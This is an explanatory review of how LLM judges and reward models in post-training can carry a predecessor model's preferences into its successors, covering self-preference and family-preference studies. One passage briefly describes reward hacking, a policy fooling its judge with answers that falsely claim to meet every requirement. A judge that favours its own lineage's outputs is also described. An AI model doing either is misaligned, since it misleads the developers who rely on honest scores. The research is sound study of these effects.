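# How automated judges carry a predecessor model's preferences into its successors

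## How language models come to judge the training of later models

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn that model into an assistant by giving it good answers to imitate and rewarding it for answers that score well. For mathematics and code, a program can often assign the scores by checking a result against a known solution or running tests. No such program exists for most of what people ask of an assistant, such as advice, explanations, or a letter to a landlord, so developers increasingly use a language model to score those answers. The grader may be an earlier model from the same company, a model released by another company, or the model being trained. Its preferences then help shape the successor, and some of those preferences may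 have nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

In one step of such training, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a request to explain how a tenant can contest a rent increase. Because it picks words partly at random, it can write eight different answers. A second model, the judge, reads each one and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their mean is 0.65. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the four answers above the mean more likely and the four below it less likely. The 0.9 answer gets the strongest push up and the 0.4 answer the strongest push down. This update uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so the policy moves toward whatever earned the 0.9, whether that was clarity about deadlines or merely an opening phrase that the judge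 favours.

### The training methods

This procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods needed a second network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO uses the group's own average instead. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the formula is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

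where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ among $G$ answers, and $A_i$, the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the push. In the tenant example the standard deviation is 0.15, so the best answer has an advantage of about +1.67 and the worst about −1.67. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers subtract the mean but skip the division, because dividing by a small spread exaggerates prompts on which all the answers score nearly alike.

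Many pipelines start from something simpler than a score: a preference pair, meaning two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A reward model turns such pairs into scores. Developers usually take an existing language model, have it output a single number $r$ for an answer, and fit that number with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from paired contests:

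$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages. Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

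Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley-Terry, and $\beta$ sets how much a shift in probability counts. The policy learns to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. No judge is needed during training because the labels already record the judge's choices.

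The newest reward signals are wordier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a shift from reward models that output a bare number toward generative ones, which write a critique before they give a verdict. Many of these judges work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the prompt at hand. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the rubric-writing instructions sort criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4, the marks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their weighted mean:

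$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

If an answer fully meets a criterion with weight 3 and half meets one with weight 1, its score is (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. This score makes up half of the total reward, alongside smaller terms for format, citations and use of search.

A rubric makes the standard visible, but one model often writes the criteria and another applies them, so a model's preferences can enter at either step. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), OpenAI's o3 writes the rubrics and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scores the answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-4o proposes the criteria and GPT-OSS-120B, also from OpenAI, decides whether an answer meets them. A preference for brevity, for example, could lead the model writing the rubric to add a criterion about concision, or the model scoring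 the answers to apply another criterion leniently to short ones.

### Four routes from predecessor to successor

A predecessor can influence its successor through the weights a reward model starts from, the text the successor imitates, the preference labels it learns from, and the scores used to reward it. A single pipeline often combines these routes, but studying each one requires different experiments.

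A reward model's starting weights matter because preference data never cover everything. In cases the data don't cover, the reward model may keep its base model's associations. Researchers can test this by training reward models that start from different base models on the same preference data.

A student model trained on a predecessor's answers picks up their phrasing and structure along with their content, even when no judge is involved. A judge related to the predecessor can later overrate the student because its style is familiar, an effect known as preference leakage. Experiments on this effect train students on text from several models, then have each model's relatives grade all the students.

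Preference labels record a judge's choices between answers, so an experimenter can isolate the judge's effect by keeping the answers fixed and changing only who labels them. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers as the policy produces them, and the policy can move step by step toward whatever scores well. To isolate the judge's effect there, an experimenter changes the judge and keeps the rest of the training setup the same. Testing whether any of these effects persist requires repeating the cycle of judging and training over several generations of models.

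*Olmo 3* gives a good reason to distinguish text from labels. The team found that training its model further to imitate reasoning text from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The same kind of text became useful when the team paired it with much weaker answers from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO, which taught the model the contrast between the two.

### Documented pipelines

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early example of a language model judging the training of a later one. Researchers at Anthropic began with an assistant that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. It answered prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, criticized each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the better of each pair according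 to a principle. These choices, guided by about ten principles, replaced human labels for harm. The researchers mixed them with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues had some grounds for trusting a language model as a judge. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, large language models that reasoned step by step did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. These results measure average accuracy, and a judge can do well on that measure while consistently favoring one style. Bai and colleagues also warned that automating supervision might obscure how decisions are made.

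*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how GPT-4o, a model from another lineage, rated answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and how those ratings became preference data for OLMo 2. For the 7B and 13B models, the team trained reward models on preference data, then used them to initialize the networks that estimate expected reward during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's judgments could therefore influence even a stage whose rewards came from checkable answers.

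Olmo 3 draws on more models. Its reasoning version imitates text from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, and from DeepSeek R1. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, the chosen answer always comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, so no judge reads either. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B judges answers to general chat prompts, which make up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reasoning model's set and 29% of the roughly 172,000 in the instruction model's set. Programs check answers to the rest. The Qwen family therefore supplies Olmo 3 with text, preferred answers and scores, even though the two share no weights.

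The Olmo team removed answers that mentioned other developers, along with reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. This filter catches answers in which a model introduces itself as Qwen, but it would not catch a habit of structuring advice the way Qwen does.

For the instruction model, the team added pairs of answers judged by a GPT model. Upgrading the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers hurt performance relative to the older preference data. The team suspected that the answers had all become too good to differ meaningfully. Results improved after they made sure that every set included answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. If they were right about the cause, it also matters for bias, because when two answers are about equally good, the judge has to choose based on something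 other than quality.

The choice of preference data affects a model's behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with users at each stage of training. The rate more than doubles after DPO and stays elevated through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone leads to a lower rate than training on the Qwen3 large-over-small pairs alone. The judge may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets differ in who wrote the answers as well as in how the winner was chosen.

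Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, describes a "self-judging mechanism" in K2 on its Kimi site. On tasks without checkable answers, the model acts as its own critic and scores its responses by rubric. Moonshot updates the critic throughout training using tasks with checkable answers, which ties its judgment to something outside its own preferences, at least in mathematics and code. How far this also constrains its judgments of tone or helpfulness is an open empirical question.

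The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how K2 was used to train its successor, K2.5. Training started from a late K2 checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights. K2.5 learned to imitate answers from K2, from a reasoning version named K2 Thinking and from in-house expert models. K2 also served as the verifier on synthetic visual puzzles. For general tasks, generative reward models scored answers by "Kimi's internal value criteria", which include helpfulness, level of detail and the look of generated artifacts. A resemblance between K2 and K2.5 would be weak evidence that judging passed on K2's preferences, because shared weights or imitation could also produce it.

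DeepSeek has gone furthest in merging the roles of policy and judge. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces reward models that output only a number with the policy itself, which scores answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging together with its writing. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. In this pipeline, it trains specialists for separate domains, then distills more than ten teacher models into one final model. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the teachers assign to every possible next token. A preference that a specialist acquired from its own scores can therefore also enter the final model through distillation.

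Developers vary in how much they disclose about their judges. The Olmo team names its judge and publishes its prompts, but its GPT-judged pairs depend on a closed model whose own graders are unknown. Moonshot describes the values and uses of its generative reward models but doesn't name the model they start from, and its expert models are proprietary. Developers of closed models generally don't publish which model wrote, labelled or scored the training answers at each stage. Outsiders can compare the finished models, but they can seldom tell how a similarity between them arose.

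### Inherited bias and its lookalikes

Suppose a judge's score for an answer $y$ has four parts:

$$s(y) = q(y) + c + b\,f(y) + e(y)$$

Here $q$ is the answer's real quality, and $c$ is a constant that makes the judge harsh or lenient. $f$ is a feature irrelevant to quality, such as phrasing typical of the judge's model family, and $b$ is the bonus the judge gives it. $e$ is the judge's error on that particular answer. Real judges are more complicated, but the formula separates effects that people often confuse.

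A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. Qwen3 32B should rank its own answers above those of Qwen3 0.6B on most tasks, and that preference reflects quality, $q$. Win rates alone cannot separate $q$ from family preference, $b$. Measuring $b$ requires an outside standard of quality, such as executable tests or expert readers who do not know which model wrote each answer.

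A judge's severity is the constant $c$, which GRPO removes. If the judge of the tenant answers took 0.2 off every score, the mean would also fall by 0.2 and every push would stay the same. Severity matters more with human examiners, because whether a candidate passes can depend on the absolute mark. This is one reason testing organisations monitor rater drift. Severity still affects training when a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score, or when a judge is so harsh that all eight answers get zero. The Olmo team discards groups with identical scores because the policy learns nothing from them.

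Subtracting the mean doesn't remove a judge's bias toward some of the answers. If the judge adds 0.2 for its family's phrasing, and the fourth and sixth tenant answers have that phrasing, their scores rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.6 to 0.8, and the mean rises to 0.7. The sixth answer was below average but now gets a push up. The third answer, which is exactly as good as the fourth, now equals the mean and gets no push. If all eight answers had shared the phrasing, the bonus would have cancelled out, as severity does. A judge can reward only what varies among the policy's answers, so a biased judge may have more effect on a successor that has already imitated text from the judge's family. The bias is inherited once the successor shows the same preference in its writing or its own verdicts.

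Exploited judging errors belong to $e$. A policy that tries thousands of answers will find some that fool the judge, for instance by claiming to meet every requirement when they do not. The predecessor need not write that way itself or favour such answers when it reads them carefully. A judge with different weaknesses should not reward these answers. An inherited preference, by contrast, should be visible in the predecessor before the successor's training begins.

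A judge's bias and a policy's exploitation of the judge overlap in practice, because a policy can exploit a stable bias. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* warns that optimization can amplify even small systematic scoring biases. Still, the distinction affects the choice of remedy. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to keep K2.5 from exploiting any single one. That may well reduce exploitation, but if one model applies all the rubrics, its preference for its own family's phrasing can affect the score under each one.

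## Do judges favour their own text and their family's?

Researchers test whether a judge has a preference it could pass on by giving it a fixed set of answers and measuring any favouritism that the quality of the answers doesn't explain. These experiments can show whether a preference exists and roughly how large it is, but not whether a successor would inherit it.

In most of these studies a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers usually present each pair in both orders and average the results.

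### Early explanations: recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other two models and by people, without telling them who had written which. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and the scores suggest that quality was not the only reason. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the shares of the vote they gave themselves added up to more than 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7 of the vote and GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.5, the total would be 1.2. Two judges that agreed about quality would reach a total of exactly 1, whichever wrote better, so the extra 0.2 would have to come from a disagreement in which at least one judge was biased towards its own summaries,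 though the total wouldn't show which.

Panickssery and colleagues attributed this preference to self-recognition. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The team acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. Fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have raised both measures.

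Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a judge could favour its own text without recognising it. Their explanation relies on perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds the successive words of a text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity, so a judge that favours predictable text will tend to favour its own. They tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the six open models supported an answer about equally whether or not they had written it. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more than the human voters did.

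Wataoka and colleagues also measured self-preference. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or about 94%. When voters preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or about 42%. The difference, 0.520, was the largest among eight judges, three of which had negative values. The team couldn't test their explanation on GPT-4 because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

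GPT-4's figure has another possible explanation. Voters preferred its answers in 88% of these comparisons, so the few it lost may have been unusually close. In one of them, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see physical objects before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave one directly. Voters preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, but both answers were good, and it is hard to call either choice an error.

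### Separating family preference from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily answer quality can distort a measurement of bias. A judge from each of four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from all four. Each judge saw all six pairings of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

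In every pairing, a judge has one point to divide between two answers. There are six pairings and each family appears in three, so a judge's average support for the four families always adds up to 2. The Qwen judge gives Qwen 0.620. That leaves 1.380 for the other three families, an average of 0.460. An obvious measure of bias is the difference between these two figures:

$$0.620 - 0.460 = 0.160$$

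Awuni and colleagues call this the row-wise contrast because it compares cells within one judge's row of the results table. The Yi judge gives Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, so its row contrast is −0.004. On this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair.

However, Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the study and Yi the weakest. A fair judge would also give Qwen more than the rest. The alternative is to hold the candidate fixed and change the judge, which means comparing cells within a column. The other three judges give Qwen an average of 0.544 and Yi an average of 0.421:

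$$\text{Qwen: } 0.620 - 0.544 = 0.076 \qquad \text{Yi: } 0.497 - 0.421 = 0.076$$

The two families now have the same lift. The algebra shows why. Write judge $j$'s support for candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + q_c + g_{jc}$$

where $q_c$ is the family's general strength, as the whole panel sees it, and $g_{jc}$ is the extra support that this judge gives this family. Both average out to zero, $q$ across the candidates and $g$ across every row and every column. For a family $f$ the contrasts then become

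$$\text{row} = \tfrac{4}{3}(q_f + g_{ff}) \qquad \text{column} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,g_{ff}$$

The row contrast includes the family's strength and the column contrast doesn't. Qwen's average support across all four judges is 0.563, so its $q$ is 0.063, which adds 0.084 to its row contrast. Yi's $q$ is −0.060, which subtracts 0.080 from its row contrast and almost exactly cancels its lift.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast |
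|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Llama's column contrast differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Averaged over the four families, both contrasts show this panel favouring relatives by about 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), because the families' strengths cancel out. Using the wrong contrast therefore distorts claims about which judge is biased, but not the estimate for the panel as a whole.

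The column contrast also has a weakness, because it can make poor judging look like favouritism. A Yi judge that chose at random on every pair would give Yi 0.5, while the other judges would still give Yi about 0.421. The contrast would be 0.079, slightly more than the study found. The real Yi judge changed its choice on 53.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so this isn't far-fetched. The reverse could apply to Qwen, whose judge was the most consistent of the four. A judge that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply than its peers will give the strongest family a higher score than they do. The study's quality controls would not remove this effect, because they give quality the same weight for every judge. Gemma's result is harder to explain in either way, because its judge gives Gemma 0.543, above the 0.5 expected from random choice, while the others rate Gemma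 below average.

Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human opinion. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them. One was excluded under criteria fixed in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was a modest 0.48. In a regression predicting the judges' support on those 266 pairs, the coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them. If the judges had favoured their relatives' answers because they were better in ways people could see, adding the verdicts should have lowered the coefficient. However, the human labels were noisy enough that they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

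The effect was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis tested, but its size ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Leaving out the Qwen judge cut the main estimate from 0.067 to 0.037. When the answers swapped places, 55.4% of the panel's verdicts reversed. The study counts each of these as a tie, which removes any family preference along with the order effect. Among the consistent verdicts the effect was 0.211, but this isn't a better estimate of the true effect, because these verdicts come disproportionately from certain judges and may overrepresent easier pairs.

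Changing the judges often changes the winner. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. Family preference can't account for all of these differences. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma often picked whichever answer came first.

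### Adding an outside measure of quality

A regression can allow for judges that differ in how well they track quality, provided there is some outside measure of quality to track. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained people scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then scored all the answers using the same instructions. The regression for judge $j$'s score of an answer by model $m$ is

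$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[m \text{ is a relative of } j] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's severity, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. A judge that gives everything nearly the same score gets a small $\beta_j$, so its flat scoring isn't counted as favouritism. Self-preference is $\gamma_j$ and family preference is $\lambda_{F(j)}$. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being scored, and error. If $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge when another family wrote it and 0.65 when the judge did.

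The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, but so were the differences between models. For example, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

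This design depends on the human scores. If they are noisy, the regression underestimates how closely a judge follows real quality, and some of a strong model's merit can be counted in $\gamma_j$. This could affect the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed clear self-preference and were also among the strongest models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from other language models, which makes noise a less likely explanation. The regression also assumes that judges and people otherwise have the same preferences. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression will count its preference for length as self-preference. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, but preferences for tone or layout could be miscounted in the same way.

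In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the share of contests a judge awarded to its own answers, minus the share awarded to those answers by a panel of three models unrelated to the judges being tested. In one comparison, the choice of reference changed whether a judge seemed to favour itself. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged contests between their own answers, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. Compared only with Llama, Qwen seems to favour itself by 2.3 points. But the panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama underrated them more. The panel is also an imperfect standard, as it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 test questions.

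The same study found very large self-preference in small models, with 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. A model that small may be unable to distinguish the better answer from the worse one. If it picks at random, it will choose its own answer about half the time, even though that answer is nearly always worse.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Mathematics, code and factual questions allow a cleaner test because answers can be right or wrong regardless of style. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems judged more accurately and preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. In competition mathematics comparisons where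 exactly one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own.

This is the best evidence that much of what looks like self-preference is deserved. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's 100 times, and exactly one of the two is correct each time. Its own answer is correct in 90 of these comparisons, and it chooses its own in all 90. In the other 10, it chooses its own 8 times. Then 90 of its 98 votes for itself (92%) are deserved, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

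When a judge defends its own wrong answer, the faulty reasoning that produced the answer may also make it look right, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took the cases in which a judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question, and asked the judge again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

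On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a gap of 20 points. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B supported its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers just as often, which is consistent with guessing. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded the control, which was the judge's support for other models' worse answers. On the news summaries from the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported their own inferior summaries about 20 points less than inferior summaries by others.

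The remaining bias is concentrated in some of the larger judges, which are the most likely to grade other models' training. On a broad test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points, and Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own by 19. These estimates are far from zero, but they rest on only 58 and 50 questions because strong models make few mistakes. The control may also remove some of the bias it is meant to isolate. Roytburg and colleagues matched answers by whether they won or lost, so a substitute could come from the judge's own family. If the judge favours its relatives as well as itself, subtracting a relative's score hides some of the bias. The study is therefore strong evidence against large self-preference in most judges, but it provides little evidence about family preference.

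The two teams also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the substitution, found that the benefit was inconsistent, and on some tasks Qwen judges favoured themselves more after reasoning.

### How much familiarity explains

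Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, remains the leading explanation for the bias that survives these controls. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the answer's first 400 characters. The average log-probability per token (a word or fragment of a word) was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. This means a typical token had a 50% chance in an answer from the same family and a 25% chance in an answer from another.

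When the team added this difference in predictability to their regression, the coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a variable is added even if that variable doesn't cause the original effect. Shared training could also make the judge both better at predicting a relative's text and more likely to prefer it, without either causing the other. And predictable text may sometimes be better text. To test whether familiarity causes the preference, an experimenter would have to change how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its quality the same.

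Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in a single style. This lowered the self-preference of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 points to 7.2 and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. The meaning of the answers changed little, so the judges must have been responding partly to surface style. The experiment doesn't show whether predictability or some other stylistic feature mattered.

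Other results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines judges that compare answers in different languages. Differences in perplexity correlated only weakly with the judges' choices, at about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same perplexity gap, an English answer still did better against a Chinese answer than against another English answer.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to current training practice because its judges mark answers against explicit criteria. Self-preference remained even among the answers each judge found most predictable, with a ratio of 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions (values above 1 indicate self-preference). The bias was stronger for answers that a judge identified as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on programming. This gives new support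 to the idea that recognition matters, but the cause is still uncertain, because a judge might claim an answer as its own when it already finds the answer convincing.

### What authorship labels do

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the effect of writing style by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each to choose the 20 that would make the best story. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

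All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average than they gave the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most of the other judges rated its selections highly too. After adjusting for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, the team found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.003.

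The Yi judge, which chose as if tossing a coin, suggests why two judges could matter so much. A model that makes weak selections and scores everything about 5.5 will rate its own work higher than other judges do, even though it treats that work like any other. When the analysis let self-preference vary by judge, the average was again indistinguishable from zero, but the judges differed substantially, so they were not all neutral.

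Chae and colleagues take their result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the experiment is a weak test of the perplexity account, which concerns a text's wording, because the wording here came from a shared list. It shows that judges don't generally favour their own choice of content, but it doesn't test how they would treat their own prose.

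In a second experiment, the team matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The label "own" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with "other", while the true source made no detectable difference. Six of the ten judges both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. The effect also appeared in research proposals, where the label "own" raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

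Panickssery and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024, when swapping the labels on one of their two sets of news summaries reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Developers can largely avoid bias from labels by not telling the judge who wrote an answer. That is harder when a model critiques and revises its own draft within one conversation, because the context shows that it wrote the draft.

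### An older model judging its successors

Few of these studies separate a judge's successors from its other relatives. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Twelve models wrote 54,000 image captions and scored all of them, giving about 1.3 million scores. The team first put every judge's scores on the same scale, which removed differences in severity and spread. They then calculated how far, in standard deviations, each judge's ratings of a model's captions were above or below the other judges' ratings.

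All twelve judges favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, favoured its own by 1.26 standard deviations. In the same test, it favoured the captions of two of its successors by more, LLaVA-NeXT's by 1.40 and LLaVA-OneVision's by 1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's trained weights and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from image descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model had written.

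So a predecessor can rate its successors about as generously as itself, at least for one-sentence captions. But Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies and have no documented line of descent, so mutual preference doesn't prove shared ancestry. The LLaVA models share both weights and training data, and either could explain the preference.

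## What a reward model inherits from its base model

Reward models allow a cleaner test of inheritance than the LLaVA family does, because an experimenter can keep the preference pairs fixed and change only the base model. If the base model had no lasting influence, the resulting reward models would score answers similarly.

### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a way to compare reward models without choosing the test answers by hand. Each reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which gives a complete ranking. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and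 scraps of code. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

Two words are too few to establish a pattern, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used word lists from psychology. Psychologists distinguish agency, pursuing individual goals, from communion, forming and keeping relationships. A validated dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "love" and "friends" for communion. Many entries are stems like "achiev", which the team expanded by hand to get 963 words, 162 of them nouns. They had ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, rank the nouns as answers to 54 versions of the question, half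 asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), so if the distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models respond to what the words mean as answers rather than scoring certain words highly whatever the question. The evidence for other values is weaker. On a second dictionary, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, but only the result for care clearly reversed.

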